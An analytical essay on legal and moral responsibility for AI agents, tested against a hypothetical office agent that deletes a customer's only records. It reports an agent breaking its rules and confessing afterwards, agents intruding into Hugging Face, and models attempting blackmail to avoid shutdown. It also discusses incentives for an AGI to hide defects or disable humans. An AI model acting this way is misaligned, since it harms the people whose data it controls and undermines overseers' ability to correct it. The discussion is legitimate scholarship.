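| | Contract ended? | Retention period passed? | Second copy exists? | Delete? |
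|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B, by majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All three directors think B should keep the folder, but B deletes it. List and Pettit proved general results about when this can happen. Those results support the claim in *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) that a group that qualifies as a moral agent can bear responsibility over and above that of its members.

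The office agent meets the three conditions for agency fairly well. It represented the folders and their dates, had the goal of freeing space, and issued commands that served this goal. If someone had moved the old folders to another drive beforehand, one could have predicted that the agent would look for them there. List treats such predictions as evidence of agency. Others, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, think that being an agent just means being usefully predictable in this way. The office agent does well on either account, although Johnson would deny that its "goals" are real goals.

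Organisation theorists add a social condition. King, Felin and Whetten (2010), in *Finding the Organization in Organizational Theory*, complained that their field was "a theory without a protagonist" because scholars reduced organisations to collections of people or to points in a network. They treat an organisation as a social actor by assuming that other parties attribute actions to it and that it can deliberate and pursue its own goals.

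AI agents meet these conditions only in part. Newspapers and company founders freely attribute actions to them, but the EU's AI Act does not make them parties to anything, and nobody could sue the office agent. The agent pursues goals, but an employee gave it this one, and it lost the goal when the task ended, whereas a company keeps its aims when its staff change. Firm A could also replace the model inside the office agent next month, and it is not obvious whether B would then have the same agent or a new one.

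### Whether an agent is fit to answer

List (2021) extends the comparison to AI by suggesting that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. If we accept that a company can be responsible, we should accept that an AI system could be too, at least in principle.

The sinking of the passenger ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* in 1987, which killed almost 200 people, illustrates List's motive for wanting this. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the law did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks that holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this shortfall in responsibility. But he does not think that such a shortfall can make something responsible. A hurricane that does great damage is not to blame for it, even if no person is much to blame either.

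So he sets three further conditions for being "fit to be held responsible". The entity must be able to judge right and wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. It must have, or have reasonable access to, the information it needs to assess its choices. And it must have enough control to choose between its options.

The office agent may do better on the second and third conditions than expected. It did not know that the folder held the only copy, but it could have searched the drive for another. It could also have moved the folders to an archive, or asked. List's condition does not obviously require more than the ability to take any of these options, though Porter and colleagues, who regard AI systems as non-voluntary, would say that the agent had no real choice between them.

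It probably fails the first condition. Most current models, if asked, would say that a firm shouldn't erase a customer's only records without checking, but they have trouble acting on that judgement. The PocketOS agent, for example, confessed to breaking its rules only after the deletion. List requires a system to act on moral judgements as well as make them, so a system that can only state the rules meets half of his condition. He wrote in 2021 that existing systems did not yet qualify. Models have since become much better at discussing moral reasons, so the remaining gap is mostly between what they say and what they do. Some philosophers think this gap will never close, because on their view something that feels nothing cannot value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons.

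List does not want deployers or anyone else to use this to escape liability "just because 'the algorithm did it'". He proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or if legal representatives take full responsibility for it, backed by assets or insurance. Where neither is realistic, he suggests that owners or operators might have to pay without proof of fault. He also doubts that unpredictability alone excuses a manufacturer or operator.

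*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects to both halves of the proposal. It argues that a requirement to build moral AI is too onerous, because moral AI is hard to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transferring liability to someone plausibly works only where there are independent grounds for holding a group responsible. This second objection seems strong. If B named its cleaner as the agent's legal representative, the cleaner would be the wrong person to hold liable, even with the paperwork in order. B is a suitable choice because it set the permissions and gained from the agent's work, and these reasons apply whether or not the agent is an actor.

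### What a company has and a model lacks

The comparison with companies is weakest after something has gone wrong. According to an eighteenth-century remark usually credited to the English judge Lord Thurlow, corporations have neither bodies to be punished nor souls to be condemned. But a court can take money from their bank accounts and question their directors, and a claimant can send the papers to their registered address. The office agent has no bank account, directors or registered address, so if the customer won a judgment against it, there would be nothing to collect.

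List accepts a related difference, that people make up a company but only design and deploy an AI system. He does not think this weakens his argument. He may be right about whether an AI system is a separate agent, since a system that people built looks more separate from them than a company does from its staff. But the difference matters a lot for accountability. A fine on a company reaches people who would prefer not to pay another and who can change how the company works. An ethics committee can respond to criticism because its members can. List replies that what counts is whether the organisation as a whole responds to reasons, by whatever means, and that electronics might one day do this too. This defends the possibility of an AI system that responds to reasons, but it does not give customers anyone to complain to today.

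Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede that an AI system's legitimacy is borrowed from the people and institutions that rely on it. They say that a government or company that fails may win back trust by explaining itself, apologising and reforming, but that AI systems have no voice with which to do this. That is too strong for agents built on language models, which can apologise. But the office agent could promise on Tuesday to check for copies and start Wednesday with no record of the promise, unless B had arranged for it to keep one.

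Legislators and courts made companies able to own property and be sued, and could in theory do the same for an AI system by granting it legal personhood. Until they do, AI agents resemble companies in how they make decisions but lack most of what makes a company worth suing.

### Whether "actor" adds anything to "powerful system"

A sceptic could accept that AI systems make consequential selections and still ask why "powerful system" is not an adequate description. Similarly, Brey (2014) calls the parts of an arrangement that have moral implications "moral factors", and thinks that technological artefacts can be factors without being moral agents. In B's investigation, the office agent would then be one factor and the missing backup another.

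Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would reply that markets and cultures are powerful too, but that nobody can regulate or challenge a market or a culture as a unit. Besides, a firm that relies on an AI system hands over discretion as well as processing. When a system that decides benefit claims goes wrong, people doubt the decisions themselves, whereas the owner of a broken database repairs it without anyone doubting the owner's authority.

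The point about units gives their view little support. A traffic light has clear boundaries and gives separate instructions that drivers cannot easily overrule, but it is not an actor in any interesting sense. It lacks discretion, because an engineer has decided in advance what it will do.

Discretion is also different from power, since a dam has a great deal of power and no discretion. The office agent used discretion when it interpreted "old" as "unopened for two years", though it had little power. Calling it an "actor" can therefore give an investigator information that "powerful system" leaves out. It is less clear whether we need the word, because "the agent had discretion over what counted as old" conveys the same information without suggesting that the agent is a colleague.

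Placing AI beside enterprises is also odd, because enterprises own most of it. *The Digital Gorilla* lists ownership, control of training data and limits on capability among the ways enterprises can check AI. Companies do things their shareholders neither chose nor wanted, and one could argue the same of AI and its owners. But the law deliberately separated companies from their shareholders, who usually lose no more than they invested. It has not separated deployers from their agents in this way, and a deployer who calls its agent an actor may hope people will behave as if it had.

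Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues write that their reframing "does not, by itself, resolve questions of accountability". They think it clarifies the options, which range from making deployers pay regardless of fault to compensating victims without deciding who was at fault. Their suggestions include permissions that lapse unless someone renews them, human power to override decisions in high-stakes areas, and a duty on deployers to act in the interests of the people affected. All of these place duties on people and institutions, so someone who thinks of AI as a component could support them all.

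### What the view implies for the deleted folder

When the office agent deleted the folder, it met the conditions for agency set by Floridi and Sanders and by List and Pettit. It is much harder to call it a societal actor, because it ran in one office and B could have done the same work without it. A credit-scoring system that most lenders use would be a far better candidate.

Calling the agent a functional actor would affect what B investigates more than who pays. B would want to know what else the agent could have done, why it chose two years, and whether a clearer instruction or a different model would have led it to ask first. The customer's claim would still be against B, because the agent has no money and B could have overruled it. If an office file store counted as a high-stakes setting, List's proposal would also require someone with assets or insurance to back the agent financially.

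The view does add a protection for the customer, who was least able to get around the agent. The component view's safeguards would have required someone at B to approve the list of folders. The duty that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose for deployers might also have required B to tell the customer that an agent was about to delete their records, and to allow time for an objection. The customer knew that the records still mattered, which apparently nobody at B realised.

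## The view that the model itself could bear duties or sanctions

The customer who lost the records cannot sue the office agent today. Legislators could change that, and some lawyers and computer scientists think they should for certain AI systems. Some proposals would give an AI system property that a court could take away, while another would give it legal duties but no rights.

The idea that an AI could bear duties or sanctions is older than AI agents. In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else's benefit. A trustee who breaches a duty must make good the loss, and Solum thought insurance could cover this. It was harder to say what punishing an AI trustee would achieve, and people still disagree about it.

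### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by Joel Leibo and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that a community assigns because doing so is useful. It sets aside the question of what an AI system really is. The bundle includes the entity's obligations to others (its responsibilities) and others' obligations to it (its rights). A community can assign some of these without the rest, so it could make an AI system pay for damage without letting it vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

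Maritime law offers one precedent, since a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim. The ship isn't considered guilty, but it is in the harbour, while its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 for a very different reason, to recognise what people owe the river, which the local Māori regard as an ancestor.

Leibo and colleagues worry most about an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it does harm years later, a search for the responsible person will find nobody. They suggest that a court could then seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

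A simpler rule would require every agent to have a person or company as its sponsor. Leibo and colleagues reply that sponsors die or hide, and that those who can be found may argue that they did not control or foresee what the agent did. Only the first problem supports personhood, because a legislature could deal with the second by making sponsors pay regardless of fault.

The argument therefore depends on how common ownerless agents become, and the office agent is not one of them. Even for ownerless agents, the ship may be a weaker precedent than it looks. *Law-Following AI* (2025), an article by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, treats legal actions against things as actions about the relations between people and those things, which would make arresting a ship a way of reaching its owner.

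### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", their term for entities that have legal duties and whose actions the law attributes to them. A legal actor need not be a legal person, because the law can assign rights and duties separately. A small child has many rights but few duties, and an AI agent could have duties but no rights.

Proponents of this view think AI agents should have duties because they can understand them. After a stabbing, we blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. A language model can read a statute and change what it does, so in this respect it is more like the imaginary knife than a real one.

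O'Keefe and colleagues are responding mainly to what they call "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever instructs them and obey the law only when breaking it isn't worth the risk, as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. They want developers to build agents that refuse illegal instructions, above all when the agents work for governments, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

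O'Keefe and colleagues propose consequences that fall mostly on people when an AI agent breaks the law. Developers and deployers would have to ensure that their agents follow the law, and in high-stakes settings might have to demonstrate this before deployment. They therefore reject the charge that giving duties to AI deflects blame from humans. They argue that without such duties, a firm could replace a clerk with an agent and escape the duties the clerk owed.

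This is a good answer to the charge, but it also means that the agent's duty adds less than its name suggests, because a legislature could get much the same result by requiring Firm A to build agents that behave as a law-abiding clerk would. The main advantage of putting the duty on the agent is that lawmakers can reuse existing law for people. It would also give courts the wrongdoer that vicarious liability requires.

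Many legal duties depend on a mental state, such as knowledge or intention. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring an agent's mental state from its instructions and written reasoning. Alternatively, lawmakers could define parallel offences that ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. The office agent might not have committed such an offence, unless a reasonable person would have looked for a second copy.

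It is also uncertain whether developers can build such agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that regulation by design works best on ordinary code, which can make a forbidden action impossible, whereas nobody can reduce the behaviour of a deep-learning system to fixed rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses the more ambitious aim of building an AI system that accepts the law as a standard for its conduct and doesn't merely try to avoid sanctions. If developers could reliably achieve this, there would be little reason to threaten the model with sanctions, so the case for sanctions assumes that developers will sometimes fail.

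### What a sanction needs

A penalty can deter an AI system only if there is an identifiable subject that lasts long enough to bear it. That subject must have something to lose, and the prospect of losing it must affect the subject's behaviour.

*How to Count AIs*, by the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, is mostly about how to identify the entity that a duty or sanction would apply to. It separates "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out the AI or group of AIs that share a set of goals. Thin identity is easier to establish. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a scheme in which an owner, Alice, could give her agent a digital credential to trade up to $50,000 between two dates. Such a record helps a victim find Alice, but it doesn't identify what to punish if the aim is to deter the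 AI.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib explain the difficulty with a story about identical twins. Whenever Betty misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either gets her way, Anna will confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. The law has to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, because a penalty works only if it falls on whatever has the goals.

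At least three things could be sanctioned for the deleted folder: the session that issued the command, the agent that B set up, and A's model, which many other firms also use. The session ended with the task, so it can no longer be sanctioned. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that punishing a whole model would also punish its "innocent" instances, while punishing one agent's ID achieves little because somebody can create a new agent with a new ID. People cannot escape a penalty this way because they have only one body.

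The table below applies the three conditions to four possible sanctions.

| Sanction | What would bear it | What it could lose | Whether the prospect could deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The agent or model, which then ceases to exist | Any chance to pursue its goals | Hardly, if it expects a newer model to replace it anyway |
| Retraining | The model, though the result may count as a different one | Its present goals | Only if it wants to keep those goals, which is also a reason to hide them |
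| Loss of permissions | The deployed agent | The means to act in later tasks | Only if its goals extend beyond the current task |
| Compulsory asset pool | A registered entity that holds the assets | Money and computing power | Yes, if the AI systems that run the entity need those assets |

None of the first three would have deterred the office agent, whose only evident goal was to free some space. Taking away its permission to delete would still protect the next customer, by preventing deletions rather than deterring them.

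The asset pool comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and an AI could act for it only by presenting a secure digital certificate. The A-corp would own the computing power that its AIs need for their goals, so the AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with others whose goals matched theirs. A-corps whose AIs chose badly would run out of money. Over time, the surviving A-corps should each have a fairly coherent set of goals, and damages would take away something that the AIs in charge wanted to keep.

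Nobody has tested this prediction about how a market would develop. Human companies can survive for a long time with managers who pursue conflicting aims. The proposal also suits long-running AI businesses better than the office agent. A fund set aside for the office agent would help pay the customer, but only B, which had put the money in, would have a reason to protect the fund.

Whether AI systems respond to the prospect of a penalty is partly an empirical question. Arbel and colleagues claim only that goal-directed systems change their behaviour when the drawbacks of an action change, not that AI systems fear penalties. Their online simulation lets sceptics watch language models respond to different legal payoffs. Models would probably respond to payoffs that a simulation set out for them, but it is less clear that an agent would consider liability during a routine task such as tidying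 a shared drive. A language model receives a threatened penalty as information, much like an instruction, and the PocketOS agent later admitted breaking its instructions. Kolt (2026) doubts more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very quickly and make decisions people cannot interpret.

### Rights as something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), two of the same scholars, make a bolder proposal about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that are highly autonomous and outperform people at most economically valuable work. They assume that such a system's goals partly conflict with its owner's. The owner can legally switch it off or reprogram it, and has a strong commercial reason to do so. If the system can foresee this, it has a reason to disable the humans first.

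They model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other. If both ignore each other, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking gives a side more whatever the other does, since 5,000 is more than 3,000 and 1,000 is more than nothing. Both therefore attack, and both end up worse off than if they had ignored each other. The exact figures are arbitrary, and only their order matters.

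Threatening the AI with fines or criminal penalties does not change the outcome, because it already expects humans to switch it off if they can. Similarly, a thief who faces execution for the theft has little to lose by killing the witness. A promise not to switch the AI off does not help much either, since humans could break it later and each side gains from it only what the other gives up.

Salib and Goldstein would let AGIs make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs done to them. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use as it liked. Humans and the AI would both gain from each trade, and over many trades the gains from continuing would exceed what either could seize by attacking the other. The AI would then have something to lose, and the law could start to impose duties on it.

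The point about deterrence is persuasive, since a court cannot threaten to take property from something that cannot own any. The prediction of peace requires more assumptions. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models of the conflict are possible and that some of their results depend on the payoffs. Trade also keeps the peace only while humans have something that serves the AI's goals and that the AI cannot take by force. Salib and Goldstein focus mainly on moderately powerful systems, for which an all-out fight would be risky.

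### Whether a stake would make a model safer

DeBardeleben's idea of accountability asymmetry rests on models having nothing to lose. He accepts that a future system might care about its continued operation or reputation, and that penalties might then work somewhat like deterrence. But he warns against building such a system on purpose, because it might resist shutdown or conceal its defects to keep its authority.

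Some evidence supports this worry. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. The experiments suggest that a threatened loss can affect what a model does beforehand, which is the hardest of the three conditions to meet. But the models responded by trying to stop the shutdown instead of behaving better.

Anthropic has tried to reduce what a model stands to lose by committing to preserve its models' weights, the numbers that training produces. It did so partly because of the risk that models will try to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues observe that preserving the weights will not work if the goals belong to a particular instance rather than to them.

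The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio objects to rights for a related reason. *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety* quotes a Guardian interview in which he says that rights would eventually mean "we're not allowed to shut them down". Salib and Goldstein mainly propose contract, property and tort rights, and they do not think a right against arbitrary shutdown would bring peace by itself. But in practice these rights are hard to separate from protection against shutdown, because a contract is worth little to an AI if the other party can delete the AI before paying.

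Arbel and colleagues reply to a version of this worry, that an AI might use an A-corp to build up resources and then turn on people. They argue that sophisticated AIs with bad goals would seek resources anyway, and less visibly. Courts could see and confiscate resources held through A-corps, and the AIs would have less to gain from going rogue because they could prosper within the law.

Which side is right probably depends on the system. If an AI already has lasting goals that conflict with its owner's, it has a reason to evade control, and a lawful way to pursue those goals might weaken that reason. But DeBardeleben points out that most deployed systems have no durable preferences about their own future. Giving a system like the office agent a stake in its own survival would create a motive to hide mistakes that it probably did not have before.

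### Compensation, deterrence and desert

The customer mainly wants money, which doesn't require a model that can lose anything. Leibo and colleagues borrow an arrangement from Roman law, in which a slave owner could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to use in business. Their "digital peculium" would be registered capital or insurance that covers the damage an agent might do. The insurer would pay the customer whether or not the agent understood that it had done anything wrong.

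However, the Roman fund also capped the owner's liability at the amount it held. If B had put $5,000 in its agent's fund and the lost records were worth $50,000, such a cap would leave the customer worse off than an ordinary claim against B. A legislature that wanted to help victims would have to make the fund a minimum and preserve the claim against B.

Leibo and colleagues write that, besides deterring, sanctions can remove a faulty system from operation, correct its behaviour, and satisfy people's wish to see a wrongdoer punished. B can remove the agent and A can correct it without a court finding the agent guilty. Satisfying people's wish for punishment is different from the agent deserving it, which on List's account would require the agent to judge right and wrong and act on those judgements. A customer who took satisfaction in the agent's deletion might lose interest in why B had let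 it delete files unsupervised.

### Liability shields and laws against AI personhood

The European Parliament suggested in February 2017 that some robots might become "electronic persons" with liability of their own. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed the idea that year in *Of, for, and by the people*. They argued that people could use electronic persons as liability shields, and that the difficulty of holding an electronic person to account outweighed any moral interest the status might protect. For instance, a company using an AI agent could register the agent as a person with almost no assets and tell a customer to sue it.

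The objection is strongest against schemes in which the AI is held responsible instead of its owner. A-corps would have identifiable human owners, who could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. But owners would have an interest in lobbying for limits on that responsibility, as shareholders have.

Several American states have passed laws against AI personhood. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee has also passed such a law. Oklahoma's House approved a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and in June bills were pending in several other states, including Ohio. None of the laws and bills the article surveys has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court.

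Supporters of laws against AI personhood have given various reasons. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes one supporter of Idaho's law who did not want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences". The sponsor of Ohio's bill gave a reason closer to the argument of Bryson and her co-authors. He told Route Fifty that courts must be able to say the human transgressed, "not some machine that somebody hid behind" (*What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, 2025).

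A ban on personhood would prevent AI systems from owning property. It would not obviously rule out O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, which treats AI systems as legal actors rather than legal persons. Ohio's bill would also bar AI systems from holding a decision-making role in a company, which would prevent them from running an A-corp there.

These laws would stop B from claiming that the agent, not B, owes the customer money. B could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, because that defence is about B's own conduct. In September 2026 a Kentucky legislator, Adrielle Camuel, proposed a bill that would also cover criminal cases. It would confirm that nobody can use AI as a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). Prosecutors would probably still have to prove what the people behind the AI knew or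 intended.

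## The view that the model acts and someone else answers

Employers often have to pay for wrongs they did not commit. If a courier carelessly knocks someone down on her round, her firm owes compensation, even if it trained her well and told her to slow down. Some lawyers would treat AI agents in much the same way. A court would treat the deletion of the customer's folder as the agent's act and hold Firm B liable for it. The agent would not need money, rights or legal personhood.

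Gervais and Nay (2026) defend a position of this kind in *The Phantom Agent*. They argue that an AI system can have intentions in law even if it has no mind, but they oppose making AI systems legal persons. In their view, legal intent has never depended only on what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a well-known American case, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested that he meant to sell. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, Gervais and Nay treat an AI system's legal status as a separate question from attribution, meaning how the law assigns intent and responsibility for an act.

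Contract law already works like this for software. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) cites a Connecticut statute under which "electronic agents" can make a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed it. So if the office agent had bought more storage instead of deleting folders, B would probably have had to pay the bill. Compensation for the lost records is a harder question, because it usually depends on whether somebody did something wrong.

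### When an employer answers for an employee

Vicarious liability is different from an employer's liability for its own carelessness, such as hiring someone unfit for the job or failing to supervise them. The Superior Court of Pennsylvania describes it in *Spencer v. Johnson* (Panella, 2021), a case about a road accident, as a way of allocating risk for reasons of policy. The reasoning has four steps:

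1. The two parties have a relationship of the right kind, usually employment.
2. The employee commits a wrong, such as carelessly injuring someone.
3. The employee does so within the scope of the job.
4. The employer then owes the compensation that the employee owes, even if it did everything it could to prevent the harm.

In Pennsylvania, conduct is generally within the scope of employment if it is the kind of thing the employee was hired to do, happens largely within the authorised time and place, and serves the employer at least in part. If the employee deliberately uses force against someone, the employer must also have had some reason to expect it.

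A human clerk who carelessly deleted the folder would meet this test. She would be tidying the files B had told her to tidy, at work and for B's benefit. B would owe the customer whatever she owed, even if its instructions had been perfect. The customer could also sue her, but B probably has more money.

The office agent seems to meet the test too, if a court is willing to infer its purpose from its instructions. But suppose the agent started mining cryptocurrency on B's computers halfway through tidying the drive. A clerk who did that for her own profit would probably be acting outside the scope of her job, and B might owe nothing. This limit makes some sense for people because they have lives of their own and the victim can still sue them, but neither is true of an agent. Keeping the limit for agents would also give deployers a reason to describe every surprising failure as the agent "going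 rogue".

### Finding a wrong without a wrongdoer

The second step is harder because the agent has no duties to breach under current law. O'Keefe and colleagues would give it legal duties, but Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin think courts can handle the problem with a smaller change.

They note that many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew. A firm might escape such a rule by handing the work to a program that, in their view, has no intentions. They suggest two remedies, which the law already uses for companies and for people whose thoughts nobody can inspect. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or they could ignore intention and judge conduct by an objective standard, as they do in negligence cases when they compare it with what a reasonable person would have done.

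Ayres and Balkin argue that it is fair to judge a program more strictly than a person, because the best reason for the law to consider people's states of mind is to protect their freedom. An American public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, because an easier test would deter people from saying valuable things. A language model does not hold back for fear of a lawsuit, but the firm behind it may well do so, for instance by making the model refuse harmless questions, and its users would then lose something. Ayres and Balkin acknowledge that listeners also have rights, but point out that the law does not excuse a malicious speaker just because some listeners wanted to hear the speech.

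Their most useful principle for the office agent is that people should not owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one. If a careful clerk would have checked for a second copy, B should not be better off for having used software. Some work, such as managing a client's money, carries a stricter duty, and that duty would apply to an AI agent too.

However, Ayres and Balkin move between two standards that can lead to different results. They write that holding AI agents to objective standards means holding the people and organisations that use them to reasonable care. Suppose B had tested the agent thoroughly, restricted its permissions and paid for a reputable backup service, but the agent deleted a folder that any sensible clerk would have left alone, and the backup failed. If the court compares the agent with a clerk, it finds a wrong and B pays for it, but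 if it compares B with a careful deployer, it finds no wrong and the customer bears the loss.

Only the first comparison resembles vicarious liability, but Ayres and Balkin use the second to discuss defamation. When a language model invents a criminal record for someone, they compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable care.

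The first comparison also requires a standard for judging the agent. A human clerk is the obvious choice, and a jury can easily imagine what she would have done. But that standard may be too lenient, because an agent could search a whole drive for a second copy faster than a clerk could open a few folders. Comparing the agent with other agents would avoid this problem, but new models appear so often that a court might struggle to say what was normal at the time of the deletion.

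### Treating agents as products, or dropping fault

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks legal scholars exaggerate how much AI disrupts the law. He uses economics to ask which liability rules would most benefit society, and concludes that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, would then need refinement rather than an overhaul.

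Scholars often say that an AI system's unpredictability makes it impossible to prove what caused a harm. Herbosch replies that courts already face this problem in medical cases, where nobody can be sure whether proper treatment would have cured the patient. He also proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would matter to the customer because a manufacturer is ordinarily liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took all possible care. A claim about a bad design, by contrast, usually requires weighing the design's risks against its usefulness.

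Herbosch sees some difficulties, mainly with very complex systems and with those whose benefits go largely to outsiders. If a firm pays for all the harm its agent does while other people enjoy much of the good, it may use the agent less than would be best for everyone. He also distinguishes a driver who chooses an autonomous car from a hospital patient who does not know AI is involved in their care. B is like the driver and the customer is like the patient, so a rule that suits B's complaint against Firm A could be unfair to the customer.

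Product liability depends on courts accepting software as a product. Gervais and Nay explain that American courts traditionally treated it as information or a service, which made strict liability, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, largely unavailable, although judges in recent AI cases have begun to analyse product design. The EU is going further and will apply strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026.

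*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a blunter rule in response to the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. A company that deploys a model would be liable for the model's actions as if they were the company's own. Where an offence depends on intent, the court would ask whether the AI had that intent, even if nobody at the company did. Under this rule, OpenAI would count as having hacked Hugging Face.

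Under this rule, whoever runs the model is responsible for it, whether or not they trained it or own the hardware. Google would answer for the Chinese model Kimi if Google ran it, Anthropic would answer for Claude running on Google's machines, and a private individual would answer for a DeepSeek model on a home computer. The reasoning is that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent a harm has to pay for it regardless of fault, because that party then invests in reducing the harm rather than in paperwork that makes it look blameless.

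"No-fault" is a slightly misleading name, because the deployer's own fault would not matter but the AI's conduct and intent still would. If B had lost the records itself in an accident that no reasonable firm could have avoided, it would not have been negligent. The same would be true if the agent lost them that way, since its act is treated as B's own. A true no-fault rule would be more like the rule for straying farm animals, which a commenter on the post mentions. If a cow tramples a neighbour's crops, its owner pays for them regardless of what the owner intended.

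The post's author also wants the rule to cover crimes, which drew the most criticism. One commenter would expect to pay for stitches if his dog bit somebody, but thinks it absurd for the law to treat him as if he had bitten the victim. The author replies that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. But another commenter points out that American prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single offence by a junior employee, so the comparison may not lead to many prosecutions. Individuals could also set up a limited company just to run a model. Gervais and Nay would use criminal law more selectively, through offences of recklessness and endangerment that concern the decision to deploy a system.

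A better argument for no-fault liability, from another commenter, is that negligence law can punish firms for learning about risks. If B tests its agent, discovers that the agent treats unopened files as rubbish and deploys it anyway, the test results become evidence against B. If B would have to pay whether or not it knew of the risk, it has no such reason to avoid testing. This argument supports the farm-animal rule for compensation but does not require criminal liability.

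### What happens to the agent's share of the blame

The choice between these theories can affect how much money a victim collects, as *Spencer v. Johnson* illustrates. In 2014 Cleveland Johnson, who was driving drunk, hit Keith Spencer on a pedestrian crossing in Philadelphia and left him with permanent brain injuries. Johnson's wife, Tina, worked for a small trade union, which had provided her with the car for her job. A jury found Cleveland 36% responsible, Tina 19% and the union 45%, and the damages came to $12,983,311.47.

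Under Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act, a defendant usually pays only its own share of the damages, but one with at least 60% of the responsibility may have to pay the whole sum. The trial judge held the union liable for 45%, or $5,842,490.16. The appeal court added the 19% share of Tina, the union's employee, which brought the union's total to 64%. Spencer could therefore collect all the damages from the union, including the share of a driver it had never employed.

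The court read the scope of employment very broadly. Tina had driven the car to a family gathering, which the court accepted was not the kind of work she was employed to do. But the union had given her the car because it might need her at any hour, and the court thought a jury could reasonably have found that she was acting within the scope of her job. The jury had never answered that question, so the court resolved the doubt in favour of Spencer, who had won the verdict. Such a broad reading would presumably also cover an agent that is always available for work.

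Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who studied how mock jurors blame AI systems, cite the case as an example of a general American rule that an employer takes on its employee's whole share of responsibility. If courts treated AI agents as employees, the deployer would take on the agent's whole share.

Suppose a Pennsylvania court tried a negligence claim over the lost records, the loss was $100,000, and the jury could assign blame to the office agent. Using the percentages from *Spencer*, the jury gave 45% to B for the permissions, 19% to the agent for its choice of folder and 36% to A for a defect in the model. The agent cannot pay, so somebody else has to bear its 19%. The table shows three possibilities, using the 60% threshold.

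| What happens to the agent's 19% | B's share | A's share | Customer's share | Most the customer can collect from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B takes all of it, as an employer would | 64% | 36% | 0% | $100,000 |
| A and B split it in proportion to their own shares | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0% | $55,556 |
| The jury moves it to the customer | 45% | 36% | 19% | $45,000 |

American law more often uses the proportional split when somebody cannot pay their share, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues. The third possibility is also realistic, because some of their mock jurors moved part of an AI system's blame to the victim. If A went bankrupt, the customer would lose $44,444 under the proportional split, but B would bear that risk under the employer's rule.

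The 60% threshold may matter less in practice than it does in the table, because the court in *Spencer* gave a second reason for its decision. It said the Fair Share Act applies only when the victim's own negligence is at issue. Eckert Seamans' *The Superior Court of Pennsylvania’s Interpretation of The Fair Share Act* (2021) says this was probably a side remark that other courts need not follow. In May 2023 two lawyers, Coyle and Phillips, reported that judges disagreed about it, while Marshall Dennehey's *Reshaping Applicability of the Pennsylvania Fair Share Act* says Pennsylvania courts have come to treat it as binding. If it is binding, a blameless customer could collect the full $100,000 from B in either of the first two cases. Moving blame to the customer would then reduce the award and also bring back the limit on what B has to pay.

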